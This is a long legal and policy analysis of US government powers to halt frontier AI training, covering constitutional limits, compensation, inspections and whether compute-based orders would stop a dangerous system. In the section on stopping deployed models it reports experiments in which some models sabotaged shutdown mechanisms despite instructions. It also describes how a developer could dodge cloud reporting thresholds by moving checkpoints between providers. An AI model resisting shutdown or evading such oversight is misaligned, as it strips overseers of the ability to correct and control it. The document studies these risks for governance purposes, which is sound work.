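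In June 1971 the government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. In a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat his phrase as the test that a ban on AI research would have to meet.

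One court has found that the government met the standard for blocking publication in advance. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked it, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data from the moment someone creates it. The government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled.

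Suppose a researcher at the Ohio developer wants to publish a method for training the same model with a hundredth of the computation. Officials could reasonably worry, because the paper would let many more people build the model without crossing a compute threshold. But a reader would still have to obtain chips, train the model and misuse it, so the damage would be neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher pointed out in 2025 that AI's destructive power had not yet been demonstrated, as the atomic bomb's had. The government can now also cite the Hugging Face break-in, but a judge would want evidence about this paper. If Congress passed a statute like the Atomic Energy Act for AI research, the government's case would be stronger, but probably still not strong enough on these facts.

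Weights are a better subject for an emergency order because publishing them can give a terrorist direct access to a dangerous model, and no one can recall the copies. If a court treated the order as a licensing rule, the government would still have to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censor must go to court promptly, prove there that the speech is unprotected, and hold the film back only briefly while the court decides.

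*Freedman* does not apply to content-neutral permits. If a court applied it anyway, the June 2026 letter would probably fail because it had no end date and the department never had to justify it before a judge. The appeal in the AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements, but the company has to file it and the court has no deadline to decide it.

### How IEEPA's exemption stopped the first TikTok ban

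A President who relies on IEEPA must also respect its exemption for informational materials. In August 2020, President Trump used IEEPA to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, and the Commerce Department listed which transactions were banned, including app-store downloads and internet hosting for TikTok.

Three TikTok creators sued in Pennsylvania to stop the ban, and the company sued in Washington, D.C. The government argued that it was restricting business services, not videos. Both judges rejected this because the exemption bars the government from restricting the flow of information "directly or indirectly," and TikTok could not show videos without those services. Their injunctions stopped the ban before it took effect. A California judge blocked a similar order against the messaging app WeChat on First Amendment grounds, since many Chinese Americans had no good substitute for it.

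The exemption is a much bigger obstacle to an order cutting off foreign customers, who receive answers as text, than to a pause on the Ohio run. The government might reply that Treasury sanctions rules limit the exemption to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, while a chatbot writes each answer on request. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept that limit. An order against renting clusters to foreigners falls between the customer cutoff and the pause. It resembles the ban on hosting TikTok, but a cluster used for training delivers no finished information to anyone.

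Congress avoided the problem in 2024 by writing the TikTok law as a separate statute. It could do the same for AI, and the new statute would then have to satisfy only the First Amendment.

### Drafting the trigger

Drafters can avoid much of this risk by defining the trigger in terms of physical computing and measured danger, without mentioning what a model says. A poor version would let an official stop "any model that provides information useful for making a biological weapon." That makes the model's words the offense, and it covers a great deal of ordinary biology. A better one might read:

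> The Secretary may suspend a training run above 10^26 operations for up to thirty days if controlled tests show that the resulting system is likely to cause mass casualties or to operate outside its developer's control.

The second version applies both to a language model and to a system that designs molecules and produces no text. It does not guarantee intermediate scrutiny in the Ohio case, because the test results would still concern what the model can explain to people. The government should therefore record any separate danger, such as the model's ability to attack networks, and show that it would have ordered the pause for that reason alone. The TikTok law survived on roughly this basis. The record should also be public where possible, because the Court in *TikTok* did not rely on the government's classified evidence.

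The power to block particular answers from a model needs its own section in the statute, with *Freedman*'s safeguards, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the power to restrict compute intact. The statute should expressly exempt the publication of research.

Even a duty to report must be drafted with some care, because it compels speech. According to LawAI, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its challenge. The case is on appeal. A confidential report to the government on chip counts, dates and test results would be easier to defend than a public statement about the texts a developer chose for training.

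## Whether the government must pay for a halt and when it may inspect

Even if a clear statute authorizes an order and the order survives a First Amendment challenge, the government may have to pay for it. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but it does not bar the taking. An owner who sues in the Court of Federal Claims and wins is usually paid years later, and the order can stay in force in the meantime.

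### Taking property and restricting its use

Courts are strictest when the government takes property for itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent of it in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government must pay for goods it takes, just as it must for land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court applied similar reasoning to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In such cases the government must pay, no matter how good its reasons were or how little the owner lost.

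Courts usually apply a looser test, from *Penn Central* (1978), to an order that leaves property with its owner but limits its use. New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty stories on top of it. The Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the interference with reasonable "investment-backed expectations," and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city, and owners seldom win under this test.

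Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that leaves land with no economic use is generally a taking, and courts don't need to weigh other factors. But the Supreme Court also said in that case that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. Chips are personal property, so a developer could not count on the *Lucas* rule.

Temporary bans come under *Penn Central* too. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property and compared the loss with the land's value over its whole life. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

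### The gold mines that closed in 1942

The closest precedent for an order to idle machines is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). According to the opinions on FindLaw, in 1941 the country was short of copper and other metals, and of the machinery to mine them. Officials gave gold mines the lowest priority for equipment, and by March 1942 the mines in the case had only the equipment already on hand. Copper mines then ran short of skilled miners, and the only large reserve of them worked in gold mines.

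On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208 under its wartime power to allocate materials, a forerunner of the DPA's allocation power. The order required all but small gold mines to start closing at once, stop breaking new ore within seven days and stop everything but maintenance within sixty. The Board never took over a mine or made anyone sell equipment, though it later restricted whom the owners could sell it to. Few of the gold miners actually moved to copper mines. The order lasted until June 30, 1945, almost 33 months.

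The Court of Claims ruled that six companies were entitled to compensation, and the government estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, stressed that the government had not occupied or used the mines. He found that the order was a reasoned response to wartime shortages and that the owners' losses were incidental to lawful regulation.

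Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. L-208 was the only order of the war that expressly shut down a lawful, productive industry at severe cost, and he thought the government had got everything it wanted from the mines once they were idle and the miners were released. He did not see why payment should depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag on the mining premises."

Harlan better described what the owners lost, but Burton's distinction between closing a business and occupying it is still the law, and *Horne* and *Cedar Point* arguably made it more important. A government lawyer defending a pause in Ohio would cite *Central Eureka* first. The developer would reply that the case arose from a total war in which nearly everyone bore losses. The government's case is stronger now than in 1942 in one respect, because the Ohio order responds to a danger from the developer's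 own model, whereas gold was harmless and the mine owners lost their business because the government wanted their workers elsewhere.

### The Barnwell plant

The second precedent concerns a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant that was finished but never opened. Such plants recover uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel to make new fuel, but plutonium can also be used in bombs. Allied-General Nuclear Services obtained a construction permit in December 1970 and built the plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, but needed a second license to operate it.

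The government had wanted a private company to reprocess nuclear fuel. Yannello recounts in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* that officials had sought the industry's participation for two decades, suggested partners for the venture and arranged for federal land to become the site. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977, hoping to persuade other countries to give it up too, and in December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings on reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Allied-General never asked the Commission to reopen its application. It sued the government for $500 million in 1983.

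Judge Yannello of the Claims Court held that the suit was premature because the Commission had never finally refused the license. He also held that the company would lose anyway, because it had built the plant under a law that let the Commission refuse a license on national security grounds. The government accepted, for purposes of the motions, that it had used the plant as a "bargaining chip" in diplomacy, but this did not change the result.

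The Federal Circuit affirmed in 1988 on two independent grounds, which the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States In Opposition* sets out: nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and Allied-General had built the plant knowing it might not get a license. The court also found that the officials' encouragement did not amount to a promise. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

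Like a frontier developer, Allied-General had broken no rule and had spent heavily with official encouragement, and the government feared that its product would help others build weapons. But each of the court's grounds is weaker for AI. Four years later, *Lucas* held that calling a use of land harmful does not by itself excuse the government from paying when it eliminates all the land's value. The Ohio developer has also never needed a license to train a model. If Congress passed an approval system or an emergency statute, companies that built data centers afterwards would be in roughly Allied-General's position, though companies that had already built them could argue that the rules had changed.

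### A hypothetical: 100,000 idle chips

Suppose the government idles the 100,000 chips at the Ohio site for thirty days and computing is worth $2 per chip-hour. The loss is

100,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $144 million.

The $1.44 used earlier is a hypothetical threshold price, well below current market rates. The example chips run at about the speed of Nvidia's H100, so H100 rental prices are a reasonable comparison. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) takes its $2.74 figure, for mid-October, from an index of actual rentals at specialist cloud companies, and gives a median advertised price of $3.53. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, shows $2.82.

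A court would judge the economic impact by comparing the loss with the value of the property. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100's worth of computing, so a site of this size would cost about $5 billion.

| Length of halt | At $2.00 per chip-hour | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $144 million (3% of the site's cost) | $197 million (4%) | $254 million (5%) |
| One year | $1.75 billion (35%) | $2.40 billion (48%) | $3.09 billion (62%) |

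For the thirty-day halt, the first *Penn Central* factor clearly favors the government. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit said it knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when the property lost less than half its value. The developer would argue that its loss includes the cost of releasing its model a month late, but courts are reluctant to count profits a company only hoped to make.

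The developer's strongest factor is its expectations, because it spent $5 billion when no law required approval. The government would reply that the DPA has been in force since 1950 and that anyone buying chips after June 2026 had seen Commerce take two models offline. The third factor is mixed, because the order makes one company bear a cost for everyone's benefit, which courts dislike, but it also addresses a specific danger from that company's product and ends on a fixed date. The developer would almost certainly lose its claim for compensation.

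A one-year halt is a closer case. At the October rental price, the loss approaches half the cost of the site. Rent probably understates the loss, since chips age quickly and a model that is a year late may be worth little. The halt would also reach the length that drew the Court's skepticism in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The government might still win, particularly if later tests kept confirming the danger. If tests in the second month found no danger and officials left the order in place for ten more months, the character of the action would count much less in the government's favor.

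If the government took over the cluster for thirty days to run its own defense models, it would have to pay, and a court would not weigh the *Penn Central* factors. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court required compensation after the government took control of a coal mine to avert a wartime strike. Compensation for a temporary taking is usually fair rent, so the developer would get about $144 million at the hypothetical price, or $197 million at October's price.

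Assigning the chips to defense work would strengthen the statutory case for a DPA order, but it would also use the developer's property for the government's purposes. The government would therefore probably owe rent, whereas it would probably owe nothing for a bare ban on training.

### Unfinished runs, weights and customers

An interrupted run need not lose much work, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights from which training can resume. If an order let the Ohio developer save one before shutting down, the loss would be mostly delay. Without a recent checkpoint, an order to cut the power at once could destroy up to twelve days of computing, worth about $58 million at $2 per chip-hour. That would give the developer a better claim for compensation, and the run would stop only minutes sooner.

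Weights are harder to classify because officials can copy them and leave the original in place. The best guide is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Yannello discusses at length. Monsanto had to submit secret test data to register its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. It found that the government might have to pay for disclosing data it had received between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after a new law gave notice that disclosure was possible.

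Weights that a company keeps secret are probably trade secrets too. If officials copied the Ohio weights, tested them in a secure laboratory and deleted the copy, the developer would lose little. If they gave the copy to a competitor or used it to run government services, the developer would have a strong claim, unless it had handed over the weights under a statute that allowed such use.

Officials might also seize the only copy of a model's weights to keep anyone from running the model, or order dangerous weights destroyed. Two cases help the government argue that it need not pay, but only if the danger is real. In *Kam-Almaz v. United States* (2012), the Federal Circuit held that customs agents did not take a traveler's laptop for public use when they seized it in an investigation, even though its hard drive failed while they had it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners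 cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees' value.

The developer's customers and business partners would have weaker claims. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless when the plant could not open. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, Nichols (1988) agreed with the trial court that losing a customer in this way is not a taking. The same reasoning would defeat a claim by an Anthropic customer like Legion LegalTech.

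Two cases arising from the First World War suggest when a developer that rents its chips could claim compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer with a contract for some of it received no compensation. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government diverted water that a paper mill had a right to draw, and the mill won compensation. A developer with exclusive use of a particular building of servers could compare itself to the mill, while one that bought computing by the hour looks more like the steel buyer.

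### When the order itself was unlawful

Burton noted in *Central Eureka* that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, as in the steel seizure case. It was long doubtful whether an owner could both have an order struck down as unauthorized and collect compensation for a taking. Yannello, for instance, assumed that anyone suing for compensation accepts the government's authority to act.

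Litigation over the pandemic eviction ban has changed this. After the Supreme Court ruled that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had no power to impose the ban, landlords sued for compensation. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium* reports that the Federal Circuit sided with them in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), treating the ban as a physical taking because it kept tenants in the landlords' buildings. The 2–1 panel decided only that the landlords had pleaded a valid claim (property-law blog post, *Here's the latest in a case we've been following*). In November 2025, the government gave up its effort to get the ruling overturned (Poist 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*).

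*Darby* increases the government's financial risk when it reads an old statute aggressively. Suppose the President took over the Ohio cluster under the DPA and a court held, after thirty days, that the Act did not allow it. The developer could get its chips back and probably sue for the thirty days' rent. If the unlawful order had only idled the chips, the developer would still have to win under *Penn Central* to be compensated.

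### Whether Congress should pay anyway

Congress can provide more compensation than the Constitution requires. For years it considered bills to compensate the gold mine owners, but none reached a final vote. In 1952 it passed only a law that let the owners sue even though they had missed the deadline. A dissenting Court of Claims judge in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* thought Congress should decide whether to compensate such losses, since courts could hardly measure and pay for every loss in an all-out war.

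The best argument for paying AI developers for a halt is that it would make them more willing to look for danger and report it. On the twelfth day in Ohio, the developer sees the alarming test results before the government does. Reporting them could cost it about $200 million of computing, giving it a strong reason to test less carefully or to understate the results. The Agriculture Department deals with a similar problem in poultry. When it orders a flock destroyed because of avian flu, it pays for the live birds but not for those already dead of the disease, so a farmer gains by reporting early.

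A promise of payment might also make officials think harder before idling a cluster, but that depends on whose budget it comes from. A standing federal fund pays takings judgments, so they barely affect the agency that issued the order. Payment from the agency's own budget might deter officials too much. CISA, which would carry out the AI Kill Switch Act, has had about $3 billion a year, and a single thirty-day halt could use up 7 percent of it. An official with good evidence of a biological threat should not have to worry about the expense.

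The main objection to payment is that it would insure companies against the consequences of building dangerous models. A developer that expected compensation for an interrupted training run would have less reason to identify the danger before starting. Taxpayers would also be paying some of the richest companies in the world, and a statute that covered lost profits would lead to disputes over what a model might have earned if it had been released before its competitors.

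A limited compensation scheme would avoid most of these problems. Congress could pay fair rent, but not lost profits, when a later review finds that the trigger had not occurred, or when the developer reported the danger itself and had followed its safety plan. A company that hid its test results would get nothing. The statute should also expressly require the government to pay rent whenever it uses a cluster for its own work. The Atomic Energy Act already requires compensation if the Commission occupies or operates a private plant, as the Justice Department acknowledged in the Barnwell case.

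### When inspectors need a warrant

The government will also want to check that the chips are idle. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and the leading case on safety inspections is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An inspector from OSHA, the workplace safety agency, tried to inspect the working area of an electrical and plumbing business, and the owner refused to let him in without a warrant. OSHA had received no complaint about the business. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, even though the statute expressly authorized the inspection.

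The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get, because inspectors need less evidence than police need for a criminal search. They can show a judge either specific evidence of a violation or that they chose the site under a reasonable, neutral plan. They can also apply without telling the company. In Ohio, the inspectors could tell the judge that an emergency order covers the site and that the law calls for a check of every halted cluster. The judge could sign the warrant the same day.

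Records are protected differently. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep information about their guests and show it to police on demand, and operators who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down the inspection requirement because operators couldn't get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment. A subpoena that the operator can challenge is enough, and police who suspect tampering may guard the records until the decision-maker rules.

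A data center's important records are the logs that show which programs ran on which chips. L-208 required the gold mines to keep records for two years and open them to inspectors on request. A modern order could impose the same recordkeeping duty, but the developer would need a chance to object before being penalized for refusing to show the records.

The Court has recognized only four "closely regulated" industries in which inspectors may enter businesses without a warrant under suitable rules: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In *Patel*, it called these industries exceptions and declined to add hotels, which cities and states had regulated for a very long time. Federal law barely regulates AI training, so a court would probably refuse to add data centers now. The government could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because of its danger, and an approval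 system with regular inspections would make that argument considerably stronger.

A true emergency removes the need for a warrant. If officials had good reason to think that someone at the Ohio site was copying dangerous weights to an outside server, they could enter at once to stop it. That emergency would not justify returning every week for a routine check. If their main aim became prosecuting the developer for defying the order, they would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

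Officials can learn a good deal without entering a site. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency did not need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from the air. Investigators could also subpoena the electricity supplier's records to check for a complete halt, since a cluster that normally draws 160 megawatts uses far less when idle. But they would need the logs to tell whether a site that is allowed to keep serving customers is secretly training a model.

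Inspection can raise a separate takings question. *Cedar Point* leaves room for entry under a warrant and for reasonable inspections that the government requires as a condition of a license. But in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a small, permanent cable-television box on her roof. The Court distinguished rules that make owners install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors. A statute requiring continuous monitoring should therefore make the data center buy and own the meters and send the government the readings.

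## Whether an order aimed at compute would stop the danger

An inspector can confirm that a cluster is idle, but the danger may remain if the model also runs somewhere else. Regulators look to compute mainly because it is easier to find and measure than the other things a developer needs. A training method can be sent by email and a model's weights fit on a few hard drives, while 100,000 chips need a large building, cooling equipment and a lot of power. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used permits and aerial images of cooling equipment to study Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, and estimated its power draw at roughly 691 megawatts.

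Compute also comes from few suppliers. By Epoch AI's count, five companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a compute limit can take effect before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They accept that compute is only an indirect measure of risk.

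### Six places to halt a running system

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. If the model produces a request to send an email, the program sends the email from an account the model cannot open. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system. The last column applies his list to an order aimed at large AI clusters.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves | Would a compute order cover it? |
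|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | No |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route | No |
| The program's server | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider | The model, and the chance to restart the program elsewhere | Rarely, since an ordinary server is enough |
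| The model's servers | Developer | The program, with requests to its tools already sent | Yes |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, if the order only blocks new supplies | Yes |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | Yes |

A compute order therefore covers about half the list. Halting the agent at any site does not recall a message it has sent, reverse a payment it has made or restore a record it has changed. Perez does not claim that the list is complete, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face revealed another site, a shared store of software components through which OpenAI's agents communicated.

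### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied real incidents, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. The models' codes matched on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of these, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60 percent. Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set.

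Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. In 340 of those, someone had a usable means of stopping it and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but the necessary legal authority was missing in 506 cases and the necessary technology in 126. For agents, technology was missing more often than legal authority, in 30 cases compared with 5.

A coding rule accounts for part of the 506 figure, so the cases are weaker support for a new legal power than they seem. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he recorded that no one can reliably screen such content in advance. He has no measure of how well the two models agreed on the split between legal and technical gaps. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed about the coding, and changed five. The database also contains only reported incidents, so a stop that quietly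 prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.

The study is at best indirect evidence about compute orders. Of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. A car's driving software generally runs on a computer in the car, so closing a data center would not stop it. Cutoffs by platforms and cloud companies account for only 34 of the 241 stops that occurred. That low share may reflect the harms in the database, many of them deepfakes and misinformation, more than what a cutoff could do to a frontier model.

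### Stopping a training run

A compute order would work best against the Ohio run, because one owner has all 100,000 chips at one site and shutting them off stops the training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for each part of a halt. It identifies no technical hurdle to inspecting data centers or restricting their activities. But it gives its lowest rating, for technology without working prototypes, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. An official who wants to stop the Ohio run should therefore plan to send people to the site.

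The developer would still have its checkpoint from the twelfth day, when about 41 percent of the training was done. If the order covered only the Ohio site, the developer could copy the checkpoint to a rented cluster of the same size and finish in 17 days. The order should forbid the developer to continue the run anywhere, and officials should also send the order to the large cloud companies. It should require the developer to secure the checkpoint too, because a partly trained model may already be dangerous and anyone who steals it could continue the training.

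### Stopping a deployed model

If a model is already in use, an order is usually better aimed at the developer's own controls than at compute. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours without shutting down a data center. Closing one data center might also achieve little, because models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several, according to Vox.

A compute order is more useful as a backup, for cases where a developer refuses to act or has lost control of its system. Perez describes experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. These tests were artificial, and in a separate set of realistic, harmless scenarios the comparable figure was about 16 percent. Even the lower figure is a good reason to have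 a shutdown method that doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as having a cloud company disconnect the servers.

If the program running an AI agent can send its requests to a second company's model, it may continue the same task after the first model has stopped. To stop the program, officials would have to identify the company using the agent and have it close the agent's accounts, which an order about chips does not do.

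### Stopping a copy

A compute order is least effective against weights that someone has already copied, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If thieves took a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and stored each in one byte, the file would be one terabyte. Sixteen H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold it with memory left over. Their combined peak speed is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 6,000 times below the 10^20 threshold that the 2024 Senate bill used to define a covered data center. The chips would fit in part of one server rack, so satellite images would not reveal them.

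Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a system is fairly straightforward while it remains in data centers, but may be impossible once it has spread across personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, either of which could easily do more harm than the system itself.

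Officials would first have to work out who or what was responsible for an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which simulated a meeting of senior U.S. security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Wasil and colleagues recommend protecting weights before developers build sufficiently capable models, since a leak could badly weaken any later response. Ordering better security early is therefore more useful against this danger than ordering machines shut down later.

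### What officials need to know beforehand

An order restricting compute must identify the data centers it covers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that covered 13 large U.S. sites at its launch. Together they held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the world's total at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because permits and company statements are not reliable enough alone. However, satellite imagery does not show who is renting the chips inside a data center.

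A government registry could fill part of this gap by recording each large shipment of chips and each later sale or move. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking technically ready and warn that it will get harder the longer governments wait. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry that tracks chips from the factory to the final owner. Either version would help officials find the Ohio cluster, but they would still have to ask the developer what it was training.

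A cloud company knows who rents its chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed identity checks like those banks perform. A cloud company would verify any customer whose computing passed a threshold, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The company already counts chip-hours for billing, so it could apply the threshold without reading the customer's code or data. It can also suspend a customer's access at any time, which it can't do with chips the customer has bought and keeps elsewhere.

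*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have such a company total each customer's computation, using the same arithmetic as for the 29-day run. If the Ohio developer had rented its cluster, the provider's figure after twelve days, or 1,036,800 seconds, would be

10^15 × 0.40 × 1,036,800 × 100,000 = about 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

Under that proposal, cloud companies would report the totals to the government twice a year. That schedule is adequate for checking past compliance but far too slow for an emergency, because a 29-day run could start and finish between two reports. Egan and Heim have also suggested warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A warning at 25 percent of 10^26 operations would arrive on the eighth day of the run.

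A customer could avoid the warning by moving its checkpoint to a new cloud company every six days. Five companies would each record about 2 × 10^25 operations, and none would see the whole run. To detect it, they would need to share their totals. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on doing so without breaking antitrust law.

The larger gap is that the Ohio developer owns its chips, so it isn't a customer of any compute provider. Egan and Heim left open whether their scheme should cover companies that use their own clusters. To support an emergency power over frontier developers, it would have to cover them. Otherwise officials would know more about companies that rent chips than about those that own them.

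Customer checks also reveal little about misuse of a finished model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers having cloud companies look for unusual patterns of inference, such as the heavy use that a search for software flaws might require. It argues that such use is unlikely to keep standing out, and notes an objection that customer checks conflict with privacy rules.

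### The damage from an abrupt stop

Perez compares some AI shutdowns to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion the operator wanted to prevent. An AI agent that stops halfway through a hospital's medication orders or a bank's transfers could leave some entries changed and others not. Cutting electricity may also destroy the logs investigators need to work out what happened.

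Many institutions would struggle to operate without AI. Hospitals, banks and utilities already have to plan for emergencies, but Perez finds that neither the emergency planning rules nor the AI laws he surveyed require them to be able to provide their services without AI. He would require them to maintain a minimum level of service, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorize payments or keep water running. He would also delay some actions by AI agents, for example by holding transfers before settlement, so that a person could still cancel them after a stop.

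The harm from a stop depends heavily on which machines it covers. The Ohio cluster has no outside users, so a pause there would cost the developer money without interrupting anyone's medical care. A shared cloud site may serve a frontier developer in one hall and a hospital network in the next. A national shutdown would mostly hit bystanders. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that companies outside the frontier laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, a stock equal to about 20 million H100s. This is a strong argument for acting during training and for orders that name accounts or servers instead of whole buildings.

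Officials could also stop a deployed system in stages. They might first block new tasks, then give essential users an hour to switch to an older model, save the logs and finally disconnect the servers. That would be sensible for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. If the system is attacking other computers, an hour may be too long, and officials may have to accept some harm to its users to stop it.

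### Foreign clusters

The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in the database charted in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. A U.S. order would therefore cover a large part of the frontier, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. That matters little for a thirty-day pause on one dangerous model, because the danger comes from that model, but a long national cap might only change which country builds a dangerous model first.

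The Ohio developer might also try to finish its run abroad. The order could forbid the move, and export controls could separately restrict the transfer of the weights. American cloud companies own many of the large clusters abroad, and the U.S. government could order them not to accept the job, although a foreign government might object. If the checkpoint reached a foreign-owned cluster, the United States would probably have to rely on the owner's government to stop the run.

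Foreign developers can also rent American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese companies may legally rent chips that they are not allowed to import, even in data centers inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap, was still awaiting Senate action in June, when FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, urged its passage. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, finds that the Senate version covers a customer who rents bare machines to train a model, but not one who trains the same model on a platform that the cloud company manages.

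### Training with less compute

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit even if everyone obeys it. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and 12,500 chips could train it in the same 29 days. A developer could then build the model that alarmed officials in Ohio while staying well below the original threshold.

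Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's scores on a broad set of tests with less computation. This would keep the rule tied to ability, but the tests are still imprecise, so they recommend a large safety margin. Officials would also learn of an improvement only after someone had trained a model with it. Barnett and colleagues would go further if necessary and restrict research on more efficient algorithms. In the United States, that would raise the same First Amendment problems as any ban on publishing research.

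Because chips get cheaper while algorithms improve, each reduction in the threshold brings in more universities and ordinary businesses, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Officials would have more clusters to watch and less reason to suspect any one of them.

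## How fast an order can issue and when it must be reviewed

An emergency order can come too late to prevent harm, or stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Congress has faced this problem before, in writing laws for grounding aircraft, closing refineries and clearing workplaces at short notice. Each time, it had to decide whether an official could act alone or had to persuade a judge first.

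| | Aviation | Clean air | Workplace safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A federal district judge, at the Labor Secretary's request |
| On what evidence | The official's opinion that a safety emergency requires immediate action | Evidence of an "imminent and substantial endangerment," which the agency must try to confirm | A danger of death or serious injury before normal enforcement could remove it |
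| How fast | At once, with or without notice | At once, if a lawsuit would be too slow | As soon as the judge signs |
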